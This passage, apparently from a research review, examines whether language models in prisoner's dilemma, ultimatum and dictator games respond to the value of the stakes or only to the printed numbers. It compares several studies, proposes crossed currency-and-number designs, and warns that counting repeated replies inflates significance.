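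|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | .407 | .438 | .792 | .476 | .274 |
| 0.1 | .379 | .540 | .694 | .494 | .440 |
| 0.25 | .371 | .644 | .872 | .455 | .815 |
| 0.5 | .427 | .598 | .800 | .432 | .630 |
| 1 | .452 | .576 | .774 | .416 | .809 |
| 2 | .444 | .637 | .710 | .427 | .910 |
| 5 | .424 | .680 | .697 | .419 | .855 |
| 10 | .435 | .633 | .754 | .422 | .877 |
| 100 | .407 | .663 | .734 | .399 | .654 |
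| 1,000 | .401 | .653 | .682 | .411 | .865 |

The gap between a model's highest and lowest rates ranges from .081 for Claude to .636 for Grok. Some gap would appear even if the scale had no effect, because each model's ten rates are noisy averages. The published confidence intervals suggest that noise alone would produce a gap of roughly .05 for Claude, so its response to the scale is small. To test for an effect, the researchers shuffled the scale labels among games 2,000 times. Gaps as large as the real ones almost never appeared for Claude and never appeared for the other four models.

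The direction of the change also differed between models. GPT and Grok cooperated more at the larger scales than at the smallest, while Qwen cooperated somewhat less. Gemini cooperated most at a scale of 0.25 and least at 1,000. Averaging the five models shrinks the gap to .154, smaller than the gap for GPT, Gemini or Grok alone, so a test on the average would understate how strongly the scale affects individual models.

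Grok's averages are also a poor guide to how it played a typical game, because it made the same choice in all ten rounds in about 60% of games. Much of the change in its average therefore comes from switching between always defecting and always cooperating. Several models in the rupee games similarly switched between half and the minimum.

### Most of the change is at small scales

The next table compares the gaps, in percentage points, between the highest and lowest rates on each side of the baseline. Both ranges include the baseline.

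| Model | Scales 0.01 to 1 | Scales 1 to 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 8 | 5 |
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 21 | 10 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 18 | 9 |
| Qwen3 235B | 8 | 3 |
| Grok 4.20 | 54 | 26 |

Every model's cooperation varied more between a hundredth of the baseline payoffs and the baseline than between the baseline and a thousand times it. This pattern doesn't look like the usual human response, which Han and colleagues describe as modest and clearest when the stakes are large relative to income.

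GPT and Grok cooperated more as the scale rose, which a fixed motive to cooperate, such as a dislike of betraying a partner, can't explain. That motive would matter most when the penalties were tiny, so cooperation should start high and fall. A fixed dislike of being exploited could explain a steady rise, because the later rewards of cooperation would grow relative to it. But Grok's rate also drops at 0.5 and again at 100. Both drops are unlikely to be noise because they appear in all five languages, though the one at 100 is slight in Chinese.

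At a scale of 0.5, the penalties are 0, 1, 3 and 5, which textbooks often use as rewards in this game. Grok might have treated the penalties as rewards, but this wouldn't explain the drop at 100.

The models responded to the scale even in the first round, before either player had seen the other's choices. Grok's first-round rate varied by 76 points across the ten scales. Retaliation and forgiveness in later rounds therefore can't fully explain the effect of scale.

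### When "selfish" players cooperate more

The effect of the persona instructions varied greatly with scale. The table gives the cooperation rate of players told they were cooperative minus that of players told they were selfish, in percentage points. At scales of 0.01 and 0.1, no penalty in the prompt exceeds 1.

| Model | Scales 0.01 and 0.1 | Scales 0.25 and above |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | −22 | +21 |
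| GPT-5.4 Nano | −14 | +2 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | −46 | +22 |
| Qwen3 235B | −91 | −68 |
| Grok 4.20 | −44 | −30 |

At the two smallest scales, all five models cooperated more when told they were selfish. At the larger scales, Claude and Gemini cooperated less when told this, while Qwen and Grok still cooperated more.

Claude's difference reversed abruptly, from −23 points at a scale of 0.1 to +21 at 0.25, then stayed between +16 and +28 all the way to 1,000. Multiplying the penalties by 2.5 had a much larger effect than multiplying them by a further 4,000. The experiment tested no scale between 0.1 and 0.25, so it can't show exactly where the reversal happens.

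Claude's overall cooperation rate barely changed, from 38% at 0.1 to 37% at 0.25, but the figures imply that cooperation rose from about 26% to 47% among "cooperative" players and fell from about 50% to 27% among "selfish" ones. Claude's gap of .081 is therefore small partly because these two large changes cancel out.

The interrogation story may explain why a "cooperative" player would defect. Han and colleagues suggest, but don't test, that Qwen and Grok may have taken cooperation to mean helping the interrogator, and so betraying the partner. This would explain Claude's and Gemini's choices only if they understood the word one way when the largest penalty was 1 and the other way when it was 2.5.

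A sixth model, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, did not show the reversal. It cooperated far more under the cooperative persona at every scale, and its overall cooperation rate varied by only 7 points. The researchers report it separately because its provider had labelled it a preview, which makes the result harder to reproduce. They say they based this decision on the model's identifier, not its results.

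### Languages and numerals

English prompts produced the largest gaps in cooperation between payoff scales for four of the five models. In English, Grok's cooperation rate rose from 14% at the smallest scale to 100% at the largest, while Gemini's fell from 94% to 60%. In French, Qwen's rate varied by only 8 percentage points across all ten scales.

Han and colleagues acknowledge a flaw in their comparison between languages. They reused existing prompts without rewording them, and the Arabic and Chinese versions describe the numbers as penalties but tell the player to maximise its reward. If a model took the numbers as rewards, cooperating would be the better choice in every case, since it gives 10 instead of 6 or 2 instead of 0. Apparent cooperation in those languages might therefore be an attempt to get the larger number.

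This confusion can't explain the overall result, because the wording in each language is the same at every scale and the English, French and Vietnamese prompts also show large changes. But the confusion might make a model more or less sensitive to the scale, so the differences between languages may not be due to language itself.

Changing the scale also changes how the penalties are written. They appear as 0.2 and 0.6 at a scale of 0.1 and as 20 and 60 at a scale of 10, so the size of the numbers and their format change together. The researchers tested the effect of format in Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite by writing the penalties with three decimal places instead of two. This changed cooperation by about 1 point, while moving from a scale of 0.1 to 1 in the three-decimal format changed it by about 10 points. An extra zero therefore doesn't account for Gemini's response to scale, but the test covers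 only one model and two scales.

### Multiplying by 3 and by 10

Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?*, multiplied the payoffs in a one-round prisoner's dilemma by 3 and by 10 and found no qualitative change in the models' choices. They mainly studied whether models cooperate with players who resemble them. The prompts told the model to maximise its points and stated how similar the other player's decision-making was to its own, from 0% to 100%. Without the similarity information, all the recent models they tested defected almost every time.

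A similarity score can make cooperating look worthwhile. In the original game, each player gets 2 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one cooperates, that player gets nothing and the other gets 3. Suppose a model predicts that the other player will defect if the model defects, but will cooperate with probability b if the model cooperates. Cooperating then earns 2b points on average and defecting earns 1, so cooperating is better when b is above one half. Multiplying every payoff by ten doesn't change this threshold.

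Invariance alone would be weak evidence that the models understood this, because a model that ignored the payoffs would also make the same choices at every scale. Kundu and colleagues also tested a version that gave each player 3 extra points whenever the other player cooperated, which lowers the threshold from 50% to 20%. Gemini 3 Flash, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Gemma 4 began cooperating at much lower similarity scores in this version, so they responded to a change in incentives but not to a change in scale alone. GPT-5.4 mini defected whatever the score or payoffs, so we can't tell from its choices whether it took the numbers into account.

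These results don't contradict those of Han and colleagues, since multiplying by 3 or 10 turned small whole numbers into larger ones, never into fractions. When Han and colleagues multiplied their baseline penalties by ten, no model's cooperation rate changed by more than 7 points. Kundu and colleagues would probably have missed a change of that size because they collected only ten answers for each setting. With ten answers from a model that cooperates about half the time, the standard error of the cooperation rate is 16 points.

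Kundu and colleagues also asked the models to reason in writing before choosing. In Han and colleagues' experiment, a model's 40,000 decisions took only about 80,000 tokens of output, or two per decision, which leaves no room for written reasoning. A model that compares the payoffs step by step may be more likely to notice that multiplying them changes nothing. The personas and the interrogation story, which Kundu and colleagues didn't use, could matter too.

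The five models that Kundu and colleagues tested with multiplied payoffs did not include Grok 4.20, by far the most sensitive model in Han and colleagues' experiment. Claude Haiku 4.5 was the only model in both scaling tests. It cooperated about 70% of the time in the original game when the similarity score was 80%, so its rate could have risen or fallen. Running that prompt with payoffs multiplied by 0.1 and by 10, both with and without written reasoning, would show whether fractional payoffs or the lack of reasoning made the difference.

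## Telling a response to the stakes from a response to the number

Almost all the experiments above changed the stake and the printed number together, so their results have four plausible explanations. These explanations predict different behaviour when the game, the wording or the currency changes.

### Four explanations

A model that responds consistently to value bases its offers on its aim, its beliefs about the other player, and what the money is worth. The share it offers might fall, rise or stay level as the stake grows, but it should follow an orderly pattern. The share should stay the same when an equal sum is given in another currency, or when the prompt is reworded without changing the game. The model should also offer at least as much in an ultimatum game, where the other player can refuse, as it gives in a dictator game, unless its aim includes a special duty to people who cannot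 refuse.

A model might instead imitate what people did. Its training text probably includes many reports of these games, so it could offer a responder about 40% at most stakes and give away less as a dictator. But the same reports usually explain that a selfish proposer should offer as little as possible. A model drawing on both could alternate between an even split and almost nothing, and its average offer would reflect only how often it gave each answer. It might also imitate different people depending on the prompt, such as the Indian villagers when the stakes are in rupees and American students when they are in dollars.

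A simpler possibility is that the model is following a habit with numbers. One such habit, described earlier, is offering a single unit of currency at every stake. Another is preferring round numbers, which might lead a model to offer $100 out of either $200 (50%) or $239 (42%). Both habits depend on the number of units, so stating the amounts in cents instead of dollars should change the share offered.

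Finally, the changes could be a salience effect. If so, the response should depend on how the sum is written, and it may change abruptly when the number gains a digit or drops below one. This explanation doesn't predict whether the share will rise or fall.

More than one of these could be at work in the same model.

### Applying the tests

The rupee experiment allows three tests, which the next table applies to Polachek and colleagues' ten models. The last column compares the fitted slopes before and after the researchers added a sentence repeating the request to answer like a human.

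| Model | Are ultimatum offers orderly across stakes? | Are they at least as large as dictator gifts? | Does the slope survive the added sentence? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | One drop, then nearly level | Yes | Yes |
| GPT-5.1 | Small dip | Yes | Yes, but it is tiny |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Nearly level apart from one-rupee offers | Yes | No, it reverses |
| Opus 4.1 | No | Yes | No, it almost vanishes |
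| GPT-3.5 Turbo | No | At four of five stakes | Zero both times |
| GPT-4o | Level except at 20,000 | No | No, it reverses |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | Yes, but close to one rupee at small stakes | At one of five stakes | It becomes steeper |
| Sonnet 4.5 | No | At one of five stakes | No, it vanishes |
| GPT-4 | No | No | No, it vanishes |
| Kimi K1.5 | No | No | It becomes steeper |

Only Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1 do reasonably well on all three. GPT-5.1's offers barely respond to the stake, so Gemini 2.5 Pro is the best candidate for a consistent response to value. Most of the decline in its offers happens between 20 and 200 rupees, which are worth about 24 cents and $2.39 today. A proposer who thought in dollars would have little reason to treat these sums differently. To the villagers, 200 rupees was about 16 hours' pay, so the drop makes more sense if the model treated the players as poor.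 However, the prompt mentions no country or wage, and the only hint of either is the word "rupees".

Simple imitation of human averages doesn't explain the other models well. People give less as dictators than they offer in the ultimatum game, while GPT-4, GPT-4o and Kimi did the opposite at every stake. The idea that Kimi imitated both the textbook solution and the even split fits better, since its answers seem to have been mostly one rupee or half. But that doesn't explain why the even split became common at 2,000 rupees and rare again at 20,000.

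In the prisoner's dilemma, Han and colleagues' models responded very differently to the instruction to be selfish or cooperative once the largest penalty was above 1. A salience effect fits this threshold better than any steady valuation of the penalties, although Han and colleagues don't claim to have identified the cause.

### Why a small change in wording can matter so much

A model that is close to undecided between two answers can switch between them for a trivial reason. Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, show this by asking twelve models to choose between investments with a single token. A model gives every possible token a score, u. At temperature τ, the odds of producing answer A rather than answer B are

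exp((u_A − u_B)/τ).

Suppose that A is an even split, B is an offer of one rupee, and the temperature is 1. If the scores are equal, the model chooses the even split half the time. If an extra zero in the prompt raises A's score by 1, this increases to 73%. In a second model that already scores A 5 points above B, the same increase in A's score would raise the frequency of even splits only from 99.3% to 99.8%. The first model would look very sensitive to the stake and the second almost insensitive, although the extra zero changed A's score by the same amount in both. Real offers often take several tokens, and some models reason before answering, so the formula is only a rough guide to the games above.

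Buchanan and Foster found that the models ranked investments consistently and almost never chose one that was worse in every respect, but irrelevant details could still change their answers. Moving an option to a different position in the list could change its score, and adding a third, clearly worse option could strengthen or weaken a model's preference for one of the original two. These shifts affected the choice only when the model was nearly indifferent.

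### Can models see past the number?

Money illusion is the tendency to judge sums of money by their face value instead of by what they can buy. In *Money Illusion in Large Language Models*, Ciganovic, Macchitella and Panaccione (2025) asked six models twelve questions from a 1997 study by Shafir, Diamond and Tversky, ten times each.

In one question, Ann gets a 2% raise in a year without inflation, and Barbara gets a 5% raise in a year with 4% inflation, so Ann's raise buys more. The models chose Ann 98% of the time when asked who was better off in economic terms, compared with 71% for people in the original study. They chose Ann only 47% of the time when asked who was happier. Whether the models used real or nominal value therefore depended on the question's wording. Predicting that Barbara was happier may be correct, since people often do judge raises by their face value.

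Another question comes close to testing scale invariance. All incomes and prices rise by 25%, so only the size of the numbers changes. An armchair the respondent had planned to buy now costs $500 instead of $400. Two thirds of the models' answers were that they would be just as likely to buy it, and the rest were that they would be less likely.

The models also chose between two contracts to sell computers in two years, one at a fixed price and one at the market price on the day of sale. They chose the market-price contract every time when told that it protected real profit from inflation, but only 60% of the time when the description emphasised that the fixed-price contract guaranteed $1,200, although the terms of both contracts were unchanged.

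These results suggest that recent models can usually calculate what money is worth when a question calls for calculation. Ciganovic and colleagues found that the models followed nominal amounts more often in questions about feelings and fairness, but also in one about profit. An ultimatum offer involves both calculation and fairness, so a model that can convert currencies perfectly might still not use the result when making an offer. Some answers named the 1997 study, so the models may sometimes have remembered the right answer instead of working it out.

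*The psychophysics of affect in large language models* (2026) gives another reason not to assume that a model has one stable sense of what money is worth. Ten models rated their feelings about gains and losses of money. The ratings formed a curve, so equal increases in money didn't produce equal increases in the rating. When the models could compare each rating with others, the curve became almost a straight line. The paper attributes this change to the models switching from associations learned in training to calculation.

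A cautious proposer's offers depend on this kind of curve. If the curve disappears when other sums are visible, a model might seem cautious when each prompt shows one stake and indifferent to risk when a prompt shows several. The link to offers is uncertain because the models' ratings were not fully tied to their choices. For example, GPT-5 nano's ratings predicted its choices no better than a standard model fitted to everyone's choices together.

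### The same value in another currency or language

The fourth test is to change the currency without changing the value. None of the ultimatum or dictator experiments above combined this with a range of stakes, and studies of other choices have mixed results. In *Would a Large Language Model Pay Extra for a View?* (2026), models chose between options that differed in price and in features such as a view or access to a club, and the researchers inferred how much each feature was worth to the models. Converting prices from Hong Kong dollars to US dollars, at HK$1 to US$0.13, left the results broadly similar.

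One exception was GPT-4o's valuation of club access, which became the most extreme of any model's after the conversion, whereas Llama 70B's was the highest in Hong Kong dollars. The results are some evidence that models can respond to value, but the conversion made the numbers only about eight times smaller, while those in the rupee experiment grew by a factor of 10,000.

The language of the prompt can matter far more than this. In *Cash or Comfort?* (2025), models decided whether to accept payments of €0.10 to €1,000 for putting up with an inconvenience. Translating the prompt out of English almost always raised the payment they required, sometimes by up to a hundredfold. Differences in the cost of living don't clearly explain this, because French, Dutch and Chinese prompts often produced much higher figures than English ones. A hundredfold difference in how much a model seems to value the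 same sum in euros is as large as two steps in the ultimatum experiments.

### Copying the preferences in the prompt

Yechiam and Tarabeih (2026), in *Mimicry Without Understanding*, tested imitation directly with two invented currencies of equal value, Tenits and Tanas. They told GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-72B that people preferred one of them, for example choosing 11 Tenits over 12 Tanas. The models then chose between a lottery that paid 10 units in either currency with equal probability and a certain payment of 10, 8 or 5 units in one currency. The models strongly favoured the certain payment when it was in the currency that people liked. This preference weakened when the certain payment was below 10 units, especially when it was 5.

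The models still copied people's apparent preference for a currency when the examples carried no real information about that preference. In one such example, people chose 12 Tenits over 11 Tanas, as anyone would if the two currencies had equal value. The name of a currency can therefore affect a model's choice even when the model has the information that the exchange rate is one to one.

Yechiam and Tarabeih also gave the models summaries of three research papers on loss aversion, the tendency to weigh losses more heavily than equal gains. The papers estimated that people weigh losses 1.96, 1.31 or 1.07 times as heavily, and higher estimates led to more loss-averse answers. But Yechiam and Tarabeih instructed the models to use only the information provided, which is close to telling them to copy the estimates. The experiment therefore doesn't show how strongly papers in the training text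 influence a model when the prompt doesn't mention them.

Araujo and Uhlig considered whether their models were in "Parrot Mode", their term for copying the experimental literature. They concluded from the models' written reasons that this played little or no role. But a model could reproduce a familiar answer and then write a reason that leaves out where the answer came from.

A better test would give the model an invented finding that contradicts the usual one, such as a report that people give away a larger share when the sum is larger. The dictator game suits this test better than the ultimatum game. An ultimatum proposer could sensibly follow the report, because other people's offers are evidence of what responders are likely to accept. A dictator learns nothing from the report that changes the payoffs, so a model that reversed its pattern of giving would probably be imitating the report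 or trying to follow a social norm.

### Crossing the value with the number

The rupee experiment suggests a simple way to separate an amount's value from the number printed in the prompt. Polachek and colleagues put 20,000 rupees at about $239, or roughly 84 rupees to the dollar. An experimenter could pair each number, 239 and 20,000, with each currency, which gives four prompts. The next table shows what four invented proposers would offer.

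| Stake in the prompt | Value in dollars | Responds to value | Responds to the number | Always offers one unit | Copies human results |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 239 rupees | $2.86 | 40% | 40% | 0.4% | 17% |
| $239 | $239 | 21% | 40% | 0.4% | 40% |
| 20,000 rupees | $239 | 21% | 20% | 0.005% | 12% |
| $20,000 | $20,000 | 0.25% | 20% | 0.005% | 40% |

The proposer who responds to value believes that responders will accept 40% of the total or $50, whichever is less. The proposer who responds to the number offers 40% of any three-digit total and 20% of any five-digit total. The third proposer copies people, offering roughly what the Indian villagers offered when the money is in rupees and what people usually offer when it is in dollars.

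The first two proposers look almost the same on the two rupee prompts alone, because both cut their offer from 40% to about 20%. Of the two, only the proposer who responds to value offers the same share in both prompts worth $239, while the proposer who responds to the number offers twice as large a share of $239 as of 20,000 rupees. Comparing $239 with 239 rupees is a second check, because the number stays the same while the value changes 84-fold.

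A tendency to favor round numbers could distort the comparison between 20,000 rupees and $239, because only 20,000 has a round half. The experimenter could add $247 and its equivalent of 20,669 rupees, neither of which has a round half. The prompt should also put both players in the same country, since 20,000 rupees may buy more in India than $239 does in the United States. To check whether the model knows the exchange rate, the experimenter could ask it to convert the sum in a separate conversation.

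The design still has a deeper limitation. Let N be the number in the prompt, r the value of one unit of currency in dollars, and V the total value. Then

log V = log N + log r.

With only two currencies, changing r always changes the currency's name too. If a model offers less in dollars than in rupees when the number at stake is the same, it may be responding to the greater value or to the word "dollars". Yechiam and Tarabeih's results show that the second possibility is realistic. Using several currencies would help separate the two, since an effect of value should follow the exchange rates rather than the names.

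An invented currency separates a response to the stakes from a response to the number even more clearly, because the experimenter can choose its value. The next table gives the value of one token of the currency in each of four prompts.

| Number in the prompt | Total worth $10 | Total worth $10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 tokens | 1 cent | $10 |
| 1,000,000 tokens | 0.001 cents | 1 cent |

Comparing the two columns within a row shows the effect of total value, and comparing the two rows within a column shows the effect of the number of tokens. Slonim and Roth made the first kind of comparison with people by changing the value of their points, and Wang and colleagues did the same with models in their consistency tasks. The usual experiment is closer to comparing the top left with the bottom right, where the total value and the number of tokens both change and the value of each token stays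 the same.

Requiring offers in steps of a thousandth of the total could rule out one-unit offers as an explanation, because the smallest possible offer would be 0.1% in every prompt. Salience is harder to rule out completely, because the value of a token is also a number the model has to read. Another check would be to describe the prize in words, as a week's groceries or a year's rent. If the share offered depends on value however the prompt expresses it, the model is unlikely to be responding to one particular numeral.

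### Four of six models or one of ten?

Araujo and Uhlig found that offers fell as the stake rose for four of six models, while Polachek and colleagues found a steady fall for only one of ten. These results conflict less than they seem to, mainly because the two teams counted different things.

| | Dollar experiment | Rupee experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Models | Mostly small enough for a notebook computer | Mostly large commercial models |
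| Prompts | No advice; four combinations of players | Advice to offer the minimum; request to answer like a human |
| Stakes | $10 to $10,000 | About $0.24 to $2,390 in rupees |
| Criterion for a fall | One negative fitted slope | A lower average at every step |
| Models that meet it | Four of six | One of ten |

When we apply the slope criterion to the rupee offers under the basic prompt, seven of the ten models show a statistically significant decline instead of one. Three of these are Gemini 1.5 Pro, Kimi and DeepSeek-R1, whose many one-rupee offers would produce similar slopes anyway. Of the other seven models, four show a significant decline, which is close to Araujo and Uhlig's four of six.

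Fewer responses in the dollar experiment meet the stricter criterion. Araujo and Uhlig describe the responses as usually monotonic, meaning that they keep moving in one direction, but support this with slopes, which measure only the overall trend. If the offers reconstructed earlier are right, DeepSeek's average offer was roughly 40% at $10 and $100 and 30% at $1,000 and $10,000, so it fell at only one of the three steps.

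Five averages in random order fall at every step only once in 120 times, so a random pattern rarely meets the strict criterion. But one small reversal is enough to fail it. If we also require each fall to be statistically significant, the Indian villagers fail too, because only the first of their three falls was significant at the 5% level. The slope criterion is easier to meet by chance. If each of six models were equally likely to have a negative or a positive slope, at least four slopes would be negative about a third of the time.

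Averaged over the models, the share in the rupee experiment with the basic prompt fell by 1.1 percentage points for each tenfold increase in the stake (95% interval from a fall of 2.1 points to no change). In the dollar experiment it fell by 4.5 points (95% interval from a fall of 11.6 points to a rise of 2.6). The intervals overlap, so the experiments don't clearly disagree about the average. They treat each model as one observation, so they reflect how much the models differ. They are also rough, because the researchers didn't choose the models at random and some come from the same company.

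The prompts may account for some of the remaining difference. Small Llama's fitted offer was 83% of $10, which left a lot of room to fall. The advice in the rupee prompt pushed several models close to the minimum even at 20 rupees, which left their share little room to fall. No model was tested in both experiments, so the results don't show how much of the difference comes from the prompts and how much from the models. Running Araujo and Uhlig's prompts on Gemini 2.5 Pro, and the rupee prompts on Mistral, would help answer this.

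### What repeated replies can and can't show

Many of the p-values in these experiments are tiny because the researchers sent the same prompt to a model many times. These p-values can be misleading when the prompt's wording affects the model's response.

Suppose an experimenter wants to know how much a model's share changes between two stakes. Let σ_w be the standard deviation of that change across different wordings, and σ_r the standard deviation of replies to one prompt. With k wordings and n replies to each wording at each stake, the standard error of the estimated change is

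√(σ_w²/k + 2σ_r²/(kn)).

If the effect of the stakes has a standard deviation of 10 percentage points across wordings, and replies to the same wording at the same stake also have a standard deviation of 10 points, then testing one wording with 300 replies per stake gives a standard error of 10 points for the average effect. An analysis that ignores differences between wordings would report only 0.8. With the same number of replies, thirty wordings with ten replies each per stake would give a standard error of 2 points.

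The wording of the prompt can make a large difference. The share Opus 4.1 offered fell by 4.4 points per tenfold increase in the amount with the basic prompt, but by only 0.5 with the added sentence. Polachek and colleagues analyzed the two prompts together and found a highly significant decline. If we instead treat the two prompts as a sample of the many ways to word the game, the average decline of 2.4 points has a standard error of 2. Two wordings are far too few to show whether Opus's offers would usually fall.

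Lowering the temperature makes the problem more obvious, because replies vary less and the standard error shrinks without any added information. Of twelve published experiments that Wang and colleagues reviewed, three set the temperature to zero. Even at the default temperature, Sonnet 4.5's offers at stakes of 2,000 and 20,000 rupees didn't vary within either stake, so Polachek and colleagues couldn't calculate a t-statistic for the drop between the two. Araujo and Uhlig's repetitions also covered only one wording for each combination of players.

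Other experiments count replies in a similar way. Yechiam and Tarabeih treat each conversation as the equivalent of a human participant. Ciganovic and colleagues treat ten replies from each of six models as 60 observations. When they asked whether Ann or her colleague Barbara was more likely to change jobs, 49 of the 60 replies chose Barbara, with a p-value below 0.001. Five models that always chose Barbara and one that never did would produce a similar total of 50. If each model counted as one observation, five out of six would give a p-value of 0.22.

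Han and colleagues handle part of the problem better by treating each ten-round game as one unit, because the rounds depend on each other and the two players react to each other's choices. But each model's 200 games at a given scale use only ten different opening prompts, one for each combination of five languages and two personas. Their analysis also shows why significant effects in individual models don't establish a general effect of scale. Differences in how the models responded to scale accounted for three times as much variation as their shared response, which was no longer significant when the researchers left out Grok.
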